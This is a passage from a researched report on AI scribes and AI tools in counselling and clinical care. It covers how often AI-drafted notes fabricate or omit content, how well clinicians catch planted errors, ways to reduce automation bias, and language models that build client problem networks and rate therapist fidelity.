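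The 26.3% figure is based on items that a good note should contain. For *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played recordings of 14 simulated consultations to five tools. Two experts had listed the key elements of each consultation, such as symptoms, medicines and decisions, and the researchers marked every note against that list. This method finds more omissions than proofreading does, because the marker can check the note for each expected item.

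| Published figure | Original study | Unit of count | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3% | Asgari and colleagues: 1.47% fabrication, 3.45% omission | Sentence | 12,999 sentences from 18 experimental set-ups |
| 26.3% | Anderson and colleagues | Key element missing or wrong | 14 simulated consultations, five tools |
| 70% | Biro and colleagues | Draft note with at least one error | 44 notes, two tools |

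### How 3% becomes 70%

Take a draft note with 40 statements and suppose that each has a 3% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Each statement is then right with probability 0.97. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.97⁴⁰, or about 0.30, and the chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − 0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.70.

A vendor could correctly advertise that 97% of this tool's statements are accurate, while a safety researcher could correctly report that 70% of its notes contain errors. The share of notes with errors depends heavily on note length, and would fall to 46% for notes with 20 statements. It also depends on the error rate. At the 1.47% rate that Asgari and colleagues found for fabrication alone, 45% of 40-statement notes would contain invented content, and a counsellor with 25 sessions a week would receive about 15 fabricated statements each week.

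Errors in AI notes tend to cluster. Biro and colleagues found an average of 2.9 errors per note. If those errors had fallen at random, only two or three of the 44 notes would have been error-free, but 13 were. The other 31 averaged about four errors each. A plausible reason is that one mistake early in the processing can cause several later. For example, if the software confuses two voices, it may assign a whole series of statements to the wrong person. A practitioner might therefore see a run of clean notes followed by one with several mistakes.

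The calculation also leaves out omissions, because a missing remark is not one of the 40 statements. Omissions made up 69% of the errors that Biro and colleagues found, 76% in the test by Anderson and colleagues, and 84% in the one by Draper and colleagues. Draper and colleagues also asked four doctors to grade how serious each error was. The doctors graded 18.8% of the fabrications as serious, compared with 5.3% of the omissions, but omissions were so common that they still made up 60% of all serious errors.

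Researchers also disagree about what to call an error and who should look for it. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* discusses studies of medical summaries with reported fabrication rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians audited a selection of their own notes, and the researchers called fabrications and omissions infrequent. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 44% of those who used the tools said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation, but figures of this kind include only the errors that busy doctors noticed.

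Some tools are also much less accurate than the average. Anderson and colleagues tested five, of which the best missed or misreported 16.7% of the key elements and the only free one 46.1%. All five tools reported the same element correctly only 35.8% of the time, so experience with one product is a poor guide to another. This matters for practitioners who use a general chatbot instead of a specialised product. In earlier work, the same group had ChatGPT write three notes from each transcript, and it reported only 53% of the elements correctly in all three.

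These tests used products from early 2025 or earlier, and language models have improved considerably since. Today's tools may well make fewer mistakes, but measuring the difference would require new tests against recordings.

### Why counselling is harder to summarise

The simulated medical consultations averaged about seven minutes in the study by Draper and colleagues and 13 minutes in the one by Anderson and colleagues, whereas a counselling session often lasts 50 minutes. Draper and colleagues found that a five-minute consultation and one of about 11 minutes produced summaries of similar length, and concluded that most tools seemed to aim for a fixed length. A tool that did the same with a 50-minute session would have to leave out far more.

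The subject matter of mental health consultations is also less clear-cut. In the test by Draper and colleagues, a headache consultation with a clear diagnosis and plan produced a median of zero errors, while one about a rash that the doctor could not yet explain produced a median of five. They suggest that uncertain diagnoses and muddled speech, such as the answer "no, no, no, no, yes", may cause difficulties. Kuhn adds that a draft may keep a statement that the speaker later corrected.

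When a counselling client contradicts an earlier statement, she may not be correcting it. She might say that she is leaving her husband and, half an hour later, that she could never leave him. Both statements are true of her, and the conflict between them may be the reason she came. A draft note that records only the second would report a decision she hasn't made. Recording both as separate facts would be more accurate but would miss the conflict. The practitioner would want to know how the client moved from one to the other, and a summary under fixed headings has no obvious place for that.

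Irony creates a similar problem. A man who says "my father was a real hero" may mean that his father was a coward. A language model can sometimes detect irony from the surrounding words, but not if the only clue was his tone of voice, which the transcript leaves out. The note would then quote him accurately but convey the opposite of what he meant, and checking it against the transcript would not reveal the error.

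*Careless Whisper* (2024), by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, tested OpenAI's speech-recognition program, Whisper, as it was in 2023. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and this happened more often with people whose speech included long pauses. A grieving client may also pause for a long time, so the finding was an early warning to therapists that transcripts of their sessions could contain invented sentences.

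Later studies have measured transcription errors more broadly. Anderson and colleagues found an average of 13.9 errors per transcript that could have changed the note, and about a fifth of them did. They counted added words together with missing and substituted ones, so their figure does not show how often the tools invented speech. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of earlier studies, compares word error rates, which express wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. The rate was 7.4% for general dictation and about 25% in mental health settings. The systems and recordings varied too much to compare these rates directly, but a distressed client who trails off is plausibly harder to transcribe than a doctor dictating a letter.

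Extra speakers can also cause errors. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) tested six tools for *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, partly by adding interruptions and other voices to recorded consultations. The extra voices and side conversations affected both transcripts and notes, and none of the tools was consistently free of errors. Among the British general practitioners who used such tools, 38% saw more errors when several patients or carers were in the room. This matters in couples therapy, where who said what is often in dispute. Clients who switch languages may also get worse notes. *Ambient scribe in general practice* found that summary quality was lower for patients who switched languages during the consultation.

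A note based on an accurate transcript can still leave out what the practitioner needs. The psychiatrists in Dubai approved when the tool left out jokes and comforting words, including an exchange in which a patient cried and the psychiatrist consoled her. That makes sense for a psychiatric record of symptoms and treatment, but in counselling such an exchange might be the most important event of the session.

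The client's own words can disappear too. If a man says he feels "like a coat on a hook", a draft might record low mood and loss of motivation. Both may be correct, but the draft omits an image the counsellor could have returned to the following week, perhaps by asking who had hung the coat there. After three months of such drafts, his notes could resemble those of many other depressed clients. One participant in Dubai similarly said that ten people with depression are ten different people. Another worried that standard wording would erase each psychiatrist's individuality.

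### Comparison with notes that people write

People also write inaccurate notes. Topaz and colleagues cite a study of home nursing in which nurses left about half of the problems they discussed with patients out of the record, along with 21% of their interventions. Some of these omissions were deliberate, because the nurses thought a problem was too minor or outside their role. Anderson and colleagues cite studies of dictated notes in which 4.8% to 71% of the notes that clinicians had already signed contained errors. The top of that range is close to the 70% for unsigned AI drafts, though the notes and the definitions of error were different.

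*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, each pair from the same outpatient appointment. The AI notes scored 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes were better organised and more thorough, but the clinicians' notes were slightly more accurate, at 4.83 against 4.67 out of 5. With only 18 pairs, a difference in accuracy this small could easily be due to chance. Kuhn describes another study in which unedited AI drafts scored lower than manual summaries, although the consultations were simulated and students wrote the manual summaries.

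Fabrication is the clearest weakness of the AI notes in these comparisons. Engan and colleagues cite a study that found content with no basis in the conversation in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes. Kuhn summarises what appears to be the same study, a blinded comparison of notes from 97 visits in five specialties. The physicians' rate is surprisingly high, given that they were present at the visits. Some of that content may be knowledge from earlier visits or the patient's file, which would look like fabrication to anyone who had only the recording. That explanation doesn't apply to an AI tool that works only from the session.

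In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, the AI notes were longer than the doctors' own in most sections but contained more substance in only two, and they recorded fewer symptoms. This was partly because the doctors had not described their physical examinations aloud in enough detail.

*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reviews a study of 710 emergency visits that compared Abridge, the tool Kaiser uses, with human scribes, who sit in on a consultation and write the note for the doctor. Abridge's notes were similar in quality to the scribes' for adults but worse for children, perhaps partly because a parent usually speaks for the child. Doctors also had to add more text themselves when they used Abridge.

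None of these comparisons used notes by counsellors or psychotherapists, who often keep their notes short on purpose. A counsellor might leave out an affair because the client would be harmed if anyone else read about it. A marking list like the one Anderson and colleagues used would count this as an omission, so an AI draft that mentioned the affair would score higher even though it would be worse for the client. Based on the evidence from general medicine, an AI draft will probably include more of what the client said than notes a tired counsellor writes from memory that evening, but it is also more likely to include something nobody said.

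## Whether practitioners notice errors in AI drafts

An invented sentence in a draft note does little harm if the practitioner deletes it before signing. Vendors and employers rely on this when they say that a professional reviews every note. Researchers can test this by planting errors in AI output and counting how many the reviewers catch, but so far they have mostly tested doctors.

### Planted errors in replies to patients

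In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors from a hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-drafted reply. The doctors could edit a draft before "sending" it. Four drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the problem, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Even so, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

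The two-thirds figure is rough, since the study had only 20 doctors and four errors, and the doctors weren't answering real patients. Doctors seem more critical of drafts in real practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots they used few of the AI drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies in which doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. Their edits changed the substance of the drafts but left the pleasantries. This suggests more careful reading than in the simulation, but a count of edits can't show whether the doctors found the errors, because a doctor may rewrite an over-friendly opening and still leave a wrong instruction in place.

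A reply is also easier to check than a session note, because the patient's message is on the screen beside it. A counsellor checking a note can compare it only with her memory and perhaps a long transcript.

### Wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual reference sources. Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), called for subtle errors that a trained doctor could still identify. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included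 how to evaluate its output critically.

Three doctors graded the quality of the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with sound advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with planted errors 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The average for the group with planted errors includes three cases where the advice was sound. If that group did as well on those cases as the other group did, it scored about 62% on the three cases with faulty advice. It also put the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases against 90.5%.

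No group in the trial worked without AI, so it is unclear whether the doctors who received wrong advice reasoned worse than they would have alone or only missed out on the help that the others got. Only worse reasoning would be automation bias in the strict sense.

### Psychiatrists and antidepressants

An older experiment did compare choices made with and without advice. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw five cases without a recommendation and 12 with one, and four of the 12 recommendations were wrong. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves but presented them as the output of machine-learning models. Five specialists had rated each possible drug as a best choice (1),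 a fair one (0.5) or the worst (0).

The clinicians scored an average of 0.357 on their own and 0.299 with a wrong recommendation. A correct recommendation raised the average only to 0.384, which could have been chance. Overall, the advice did not improve their scores, although a clinician who followed it every time would have scored 0.667. So the clinicians were fairly sceptical of the advice, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. Their confidence hardly changed, averaging 3.67 out of 5 without advice and 3.62 with wrong advice, so a clinician who felt sure of a choice had no reason to look at it again.

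The experiment predates ChatGPT, and wrong advice had a small effect. The low scores also suggest that participants often disagreed with the five specialists about what a good choice was. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that clinicians who distrust the software will judge better. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning followed the recommendations far less often than those who were not familiar at all, but greater familiarity was associated with lower accuracy and higher confidence.

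Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions, at least in reading X-rays. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

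### A faulty summary beside the full note

The Toronto study *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues, 2023) is the experiment closest to a counsellor checking a draft note. In it, 83 psychiatrists and trainees read notes from four visits by an invented patient with depression and social anxiety. After each note, they rated a summary of it and a treatment recommendation from 1 to 5. Two of the four summaries were poor, and one of these left out the side effects of the patient's medication and serious stresses in her life.

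The psychiatrists noticed that something was wrong, but they marked down poor summaries much less than wrong recommendations. Wrong recommendations averaged 1.80, against 3.37 for correct ones. Poor summaries averaged 2.95, close to the middle of the scale, against 3.60 for good ones. The participants had just read the full note, so they were well placed to spot omissions. Maslej and colleagues suggest that a poor summary may have seemed less dangerous, or that psychiatrists may differ about which details matter. Both explanations would also apply to counselling.

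Half of the participants believed that AI had produced the material, and half believed that the patient's own psychiatrist had. Those who believed it was AI rated both good and bad summaries about 0.4 points lower. The gap was smaller for accuracy and disappeared for completeness, which can both be rated only by checking the note. A general suspicion of AI therefore doesn't help readers pick out the bad summaries. These results are only ratings, and Maslej and colleagues did not test whether a poor summary would have changed anyone's treatment.

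### From doctors to counsellors

No published trial seems to have measured how many planted errors counsellors, psychotherapists or coaches catch in AI drafts. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review, relies on a trial with physicians when it discusses automation bias in clinical decisions.

The tendency probably carries over to counselling. It has appeared in different kinds of doctors doing different tasks, including some with training in AI, and nothing about a counselling qualification would obviously prevent it. The size of the effect is harder to predict. A counsellor who has spent fifty minutes with a client knows things about the session that the doctors in these experiments couldn't know about patients they had only read about. If she read far enough into the draft, she would surely notice a pregnancy nobody had mentioned.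 But many statements in her notes can't be checked against an outside standard. Nobody can look up whether a client was "ambivalent about the separation" or had almost decided, the way a doctor can look up whether a drug raises blood pressure.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary practice that found no sign that AI text influenced doctors. Some doctors received an assessment that a chatbot had prepared before the consultation. A classifier trained to distinguish their notes from those of doctors without an assessment did little better than guessing, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is reassuring about wholesale copying but is weaker evidence about whether doctors notice errors, because a sound assessment would lead a doctor to the same note anyway, and the effect of a few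 wrong ones would not show up in a comparison of whole groups.

### How much checking people do

*For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider health care, reports simulation evidence that editing a draft note takes 4.5 minutes on average. At that rate, a counsellor with 25 sessions a week would spend nearly two hours editing notes. Some practitioners evidently spend less, such as Kym Tolson, who takes two minutes per note, including her double and triple checks.

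British general practitioners differ widely in how much of their AI drafts they correct. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 41% of the 141 doctors who used AI scribes said they corrected nearly all their documentation, while 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less. Part of the difference probably lies in how closely they read the drafts, since 86% of them used the same product, Heidi, though differences in tool quality or in the difficulty of consultations may also contribute. One doctor complained that the tool "makes every consult look the same", which made reviewing the notes less meaningful.

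Social workers are a closer comparison for counsellors, since they also hold long and often painful conversations and write them up alone. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 English and Scottish local authorities between spring and autumn 2025. It looked at how AI transcription tools shift accountability and risk as well as workload (CASCAIDr, 2026). *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the interviewees disagreed widely about how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for oversight. Interviews can't show how many errors got through. But if a social worker believes that her manager or the vendor has tested the tool, while the manager believes that she reads every line, the draft may go into the file with hardly any check.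 In *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), the Institute's Imogen Parker warned of potentially serious consequences if staff don't review the outputs properly.

### Why a faulty draft gets through

A fluent draft looks as if someone has already checked it. Errors from older dictation software were more often easy to notice. The software might turn "low mood" into "slow mood", and a reader would stop at the odd phrase. A language model given the same error may change it to "slowed thinking", which reads like a clinical observation.

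*For the record* cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The doctors did far worse with AI replies, perhaps partly because speech recognition mistakes are easier to see. Togunwa and Platt (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, argue that AI errors may stand out less than clinicians' own, so people accept the draft as "the note" until they find a glaring error. *Augmentation or erosion?* says it is plausible that fluent language has this effect, but that none of the studies it identified tested it.

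An AI tool can reverse a finding by leaving out one word. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes a case from Healthwatch England, which represents patients. A scan had shown "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage linked to multiple sclerosis, but the AI tool recorded demyelination. The sentence was still correct English, and patients, who knew their own history, were the ones catching errors of this kind.

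A counsellor who opens the draft in the evening remembers the outline of the session and a few vivid moments. The draft fills in the rest, and as she reads it she may feel that she is remembering. Eyewitness research since the 1970s has shown that people who read a misleading account of something they saw often later report the false details as their own memories. A draft note is a similar kind of account, and the counsellor reads it while her original memory is fading. By the following week, she may not remember the session independently of the note she signed.

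The false detail can then influence what the practitioner does. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians decided how much of a drug to give to patients whom an AI system had wrongly labelled as highly sensitive to it. Most gave those patients more doses, whatever their attitude to AI, and then judged the drug to be more effective for them, so acting on the label had produced evidence for it. Similarly, a counsellor who has read that a client "fears abandonment" may ask about abandonment more often and therefore gather more material about it.

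Omissions are harder to catch, because only the practitioner's memory can supply what is missing. Ontario's Auditor General found that 17 of 20 approved AI scribes omitted key mental health details in at least one test, according to Trust the Evidence's *The AI Scribe Illusion*.

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as observers do with weapons in laboratory versions of baggage screening. The experiments with doctors could not show this effect, because between about a fifth and a half of the AI outputs were faulty. A counsellor whose tool has produced forty notes in a row without an error is closer to the position of the radiologists after their ten correct suggestions, and she may well catch a smaller share of errors than the doctors did.

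### A year of notes

The number of errors that stay in the record depends on how often drafts are faulty and on how many of the faulty ones the practitioner catches:

errors left = number of notes × share faulty × (1 − share caught).

The figures below are made up for illustration. They cover 1,000 notes, or about forty weeks' work at 25 sessions a week. A "faulty" draft has an error serious enough to matter.

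| Faulty drafts | Share caught | Caught | Left in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (50 notes) | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| 3% (30 notes) | 20% | 6 | 24 |
| 1% (10 notes) | 20% | 2 | 8 |

Suppose a practitioner uses 1,000 AI drafts a year, and the vendor improves the tool so that 3% of them are faulty instead of 5%. If she relaxes and her catch rate falls from 60% to 20%, she will miss 24 faulty drafts a year instead of 20. But she will find only six instead of 30, so the tool will seem five times better to her.

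A large enough improvement in the tool outweighs careless checking. If practitioners catch only 20% of errors, the tool breaks even with the first row of the table when 2.5% of drafts are faulty, and any lower rate is a gain. At 1%, only eight errors remain. The argument for better tools is therefore sound, provided that someone measures the errors left in signed notes. Vendors can measure the table's first column in a laboratory, but the last column depends on the people who use the tool, and practitioners can't count the errors they have missed.

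If practitioners notice errors at the same rate as the doctors who edited patient messages, they would catch about a third of them. If 5% of drafts contained an error, about 33 errors per 1,000 drafts would then remain in the record.

### Writing one's own impression first

Before opening the draft, a counsellor can write a few lines about the session, perhaps covering what mattered most, any risk, the client's nonverbal behaviour, and what she was unsure about. This takes two or three minutes if she does it right after the session. Comparing her notes with the draft can reveal omissions, and writing them first also guards against anchoring on the draft.

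There is indirect but fairly good evidence that forming a view before seeing the AI's helps people avoid relying on its errors. Maslej and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on incorrect AI recommendations if they made an initial decision alone or if the recommendation appeared after a delay, but they note that nobody had explored this for psychiatric care. People who commit to a view first still seem to learn from the AI. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot, and their accuracy rose. This before-and-after comparison can't show whether the order helped.

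The method uses up some of the time the tool was meant to save, and it works only while the counsellor's memory is fresh. If she writes her lines at the end of the day, she will leave out much of what the draft leaves out. If she writes them after glancing at the draft, they are of very little use.

### Warnings, explanations and links

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a trial of two warnings for doctors using ChatGPT. Doctors would first see how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, then see a traffic-light colour and an accuracy score for each recommendation, both based on the average judgement of three other language models from different companies. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the result. Seventy-two doctors worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of them faulty, and those who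 saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't. The plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be slight or considerable. Because doctors received both warnings together, the trial can't separate their effects.

A similar light beside each sentence of a draft note could show a tired counsellor which lines most need attention. However, the checking model would need the transcript and could not catch errors already in the transcript. Green lights might also discourage her from reading the lines marked green.

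Explanations of the AI's conclusions have done badly in tests. When Jacobs and colleagues listed the parts of a patient's history behind a wrong recommendation, the clinicians' average fell to 0.262, the lowest in the experiment, although the differences between types of explanation were too uncertain to rank them. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a study in which clinicians with biased AI predictions were right 61.7% of the time. Adding explanations raised this to 63.9%, which was not a significant improvement. A reason makes a conclusion more persuasive whether or not it is true, so a draft that reads "low risk, as the client described plans for the summer" may get less scrutiny than one that reads only "low risk".

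Linking each sentence of the note to the matching passage in the transcript is more promising in principle, because the links lead to evidence instead of more argument. A counsellor who doubts "history of self-harm" can click on it and see the client's words, or see that there are none, in seconds rather than the minutes it would take to search the transcript. This works well for fabrications and misattributions, but only if she first doubts the sentence, and it doesn't help with omissions, which have no sentence to click on. A tool could also mark long stretches of the transcript that no sentence in the note draws on. In the session where a client spoke for ten minutes about his mother's death, this would immediately show how much the single line on bereavement had left out. Both features require the vendor to keep the transcript until the practitioner has finished checking.

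### Random audits

An audit can find errors the practitioner missed. Someone else compares a random sample of signed notes with the session recordings, which requires that the clients consent and that the recordings still exist. The sample must be random rather than drawn from complaints, because people only complain about errors they have noticed.

Outside coaching and counselling, the British Home Office uses AI to summarise interviews with asylum seekers, and the official who decides the claim reads the summary. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that the ministry checked 203 summaries and 45 (22%) failed. The ministry has not published its marking form, so a failure may be anything from poor layout to an invented account of persecution. Claimants never see the summaries, so they cannot correct them.

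Audits work poorly for a counsellor working alone. If 3% of her signed notes are faulty and her supervisor checks 20, the chance of finding at least one faulty note is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. More often than not, the supervisor would find nothing and both would feel reassured. A service with many practitioners can do better by pooling its notes. If it checks 300 at random and finds no serious error, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Listening to 300 sessions is a lot of work, but a large employer or a vendor could manage it. A solo practitioner might get more from meeting her supervisor once a month to compare one session's recording with its note, mainly to learn what kinds of thing her tool leaves out.

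### Loss of skill

Practitioners who stop writing notes may also become worse at the thinking that goes into them. To write a note, a counsellor has to decide what mattered in a session, and a formulation often begins with that decision. Togunwa and Platt worry that reliance on AI text may reduce this kind of reflection and encourage passive acceptance. Their paper is a commentary and does not measure these effects.

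The measurements come from tasks very unlike counselling. A study of four Polish endoscopy centres, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres introduced an AI aid. The share in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28% to 22%. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients or workload may have changed over the same months. Spotting a growth on a screen is a perceptual skill, which may fade differently from the ability to make sense of a conversation.

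People can pick up an AI system's mistakes as well as lose their own ability. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, volunteers classified tissue images with help from a system that was consistently wrong about one kind of sample, and they kept making the same error after the help stopped. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* used a similar task and found that a warning reduced this effect. The volunteers were new to the task and had no established habits to rely on.

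An experienced counsellor who starts using AI to draft her notes has years of practice in deciding what matters, and she may keep most of that skill. A student who has used AI drafts since her first placement may never acquire it. If her tool regularly puts grief in the last line, she may come to think it belongs there. Her supervisor could ask her to write her first hundred notes unaided, then try the software once she can tell what it has missed.

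## Finding themes and rating therapists from session transcripts

Even when software writes a counsellor's notes, she still has to work out what keeps the client's difficulties going. Some researchers want software to draft that explanation too. In *Testing the Utility of Using Large Language Models to Create Personalized Networks*, Ong, Arnaout and colleagues (2025) built a system that turns a session transcript into a diagram of the client's problems, with arrows showing which problems worsen or ease others.

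Some therapists already use diagrams of this kind, known as networks, to choose what to work on. Producing a network statistically takes at least 100 sets of questionnaire answers from the same client, and the network covers only the problems listed on the questionnaire. For a transcript, the client only has to agree to be recorded, and the transcript may contain problems nobody thought to ask about. Ong and colleagues worked with 77 one-hour sessions from 2023, in which two therapists treated six clients, five for generalised anxiety and one for depression.

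### From transcript to network

The system first extracts the relevant remarks. To set a standard for it, three therapists sorted 8,028 of the 52,799 remarks by hand, with two judging each one. They decided whether a remark concerned the client's difficulties or treatment, rather than scheduling or small talk, and put the relevant ones under nine headings such as feelings, thoughts and sense of self. A language model then did the same job, given each remark, the talk around it and some sorted examples. It found over 90% of the relevant remarks. This measure doesn't count irrelevant remarks that are wrongly included, so a model that marked every remark as relevant would score 100%.

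The therapists often disagreed with each other. Researchers usually express agreement as Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If two people would agree on half the remarks by chance but agree on 79%, kappa is 0.58. The therapists' kappa for judging relevance was also 0.58. The researchers counted a remark as relevant even if only one therapist thought it was, so the standard leaned towards including too much.

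In the next step, clustering, the model lists possible themes and assigns each remark to one or more of them. It should group remarks by the purpose that the behaviour they describe serves for the client rather than by their wording, so that burying oneself in work and scrolling through social media could both come under "distraction from distressing emotions". The model starts to guess at this step, because a client who scrolls at midnight may simply be bored.

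To link the themes, three different language models assess whether either theme in each pair affects the other. The system draws an arrow if at least two models agree that one does. It gives the arrow the highest strength that any of the agreeing models chose, so the arrow can look stronger than their typical rating. It then picks one explanation at random from the models that chose that strength.

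The network for one client's sixth session showed that phone games relieved her exhaustion for a while and then made her feel guilty. A therapist can see that at a glance, which isn't possible with an hour of transcript.

### What "clinically useful" meant

Raters scored the themes from 1 to 3. The final version averaged 2.15 for clinical relevance, 2.25 for novelty and 2.22 for usefulness, all a little above "moderate". For usefulness, raters judged whether the network supports clinical decision making. Their answers were opinions, since no therapist had used a network to make a decision.

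The raters compared the themes with the extracted remarks, so they could easily miss any remark that the model had missed during extraction. Between rounds, the researchers corrected some of the model's output and gave it the corrected versions as examples. Usefulness rose from 1.92 to 2.22 over these rounds, but part of the rise may only reflect the model having learned the team's preferences.

Ong and colleagues combined eight ratings into a total score. Novelty counted for 20% of it, while keeping irrelevant remarks out of a theme counted for 7%. This weighting suits a tool meant to show therapists something new, but a false theme can easily seem novel.

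Raters agreed little on the measures of whether a network represented its material faithfully, with kappa ranging from 0 to 0.28. They also compared three versions of the arrows for each of 32 sessions. They agreed fairly well on which version was clearest (0.61), less on which had the more meaningful connections (0.40), and hardly at all on which gave deeper insight into the client (0.10). The raters only chose the best of the three versions, so even the one they preferred could have been wrong.

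The researchers compared the networks of two randomly chosen clients with the original treatment study and found the same main problems. One of the two had improved fastest according to her questionnaires, and her later networks had fewer connections. But some of the researchers had run the original study and knew how both treatments had gone.

Ong and colleagues say that therapists should treat the networks as hypotheses, and that the real test is whether clients do better. They argue that a network could be "reliably useful even if not reliably accurate". That is possible, because a mistaken theme can start a good conversation, but it can also take up a month of sessions. Only a study of treatment outcomes could show which happens more often.

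### Rating the therapist

Software can also use a transcript to rate a therapist's fidelity, meaning how faithfully and competently they deliver a treatment method. Experts normally assess fidelity with a checklist, which often takes longer than the session itself, so few therapists outside research get this feedback. In *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the assessment with three open-weight models, which a clinic can download and run on its own computers without sending transcripts to a vendor.

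The sessions came from a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on thoughts and habits, for people with schizophrenia and related conditions. The checklist has 60 items in ten categories of six. One item is whether the therapist and client set an agenda. An item counts as met if the therapist did it or had good reason to leave it out. Two expert supervisors rated 30 sessions between them, which gave 1,800 ratings to compare with the models'. Both rated ten of the sessions, and on those 600 items they agreed with a kappa of 0.71.

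Pillai and colleagues tested whether a model does better with the whole checklist at once or with one category at a time. The table gives each model's agreement with the experts when it had to quote evidence from the transcript before scoring.

| Model | All 60 items at once | Six items at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 0.44 | 0.44 |

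Splitting the task greatly improved one model's ratings but didn't help the others. The largest model did best, with an agreement of 0.50, when it rated all 60 items together and then revised its ratings after a second copy of the model criticized them. Pillai and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model, splitting and reasoning, and picked the best using the same 30 sessions, so some of its lead is probably luck and its agreement on new sessions may be lower.

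The researchers chose Qwen, rating six items at a time, partly because it wrongly marked items as met about as often as it wrongly marked them as unmet. Its estimate of how often therapists met the items overall therefore needed a correction of only about one percentage point. This helps a clinic that wants an average for its whole staff, but an individual therapist's session could still be rated much too high or too low.

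The chosen model was much better at rating some skills than others. On a measure where guessing scores 0.50, it reached 0.87 for social skills training, which involves role play that is easy to recognise in a transcript. It scored close to guessing on three skills that many counsellors would consider central to their work: guided discovery (using questions to help clients reach their own conclusions) at 0.55, asking for feedback at 0.54 and collaboration at 0.53.

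Some items can't be rated properly from text, such as whether the therapist's tone of voice was empathetic or whether she spoke without frequent hesitations. The researchers had deleted every "um" and "uh" from the transcripts before the models rated them. The models still had to answer yes or no, so their scores on these items were unsupported inferences.

Pillai and colleagues also ran the system on 102 sessions from a separate trial, in which one therapist gave some clients CBT and others supportive conversation. The CBT sessions scored significantly higher on four of five CBT skills, but not on guided discovery. The system can evidently detect whether CBT took place, but because no expert had rated these sessions, they provide no evidence on whether it can distinguish good CBT from mediocre CBT.

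A model may also rank performances correctly but score them inaccurately. In *Mind Companion* (2026), a language model scored therapy replies written by another model and by human therapists. It ranked the two groups in the same order as human experts did, but gave the AI replies an average score of 6.65, compared with the experts' 5.30. If a clinic set a pass mark of 6, the average AI score would be a pass according to the model but a fail according to the experts.

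### Feedback for supervision

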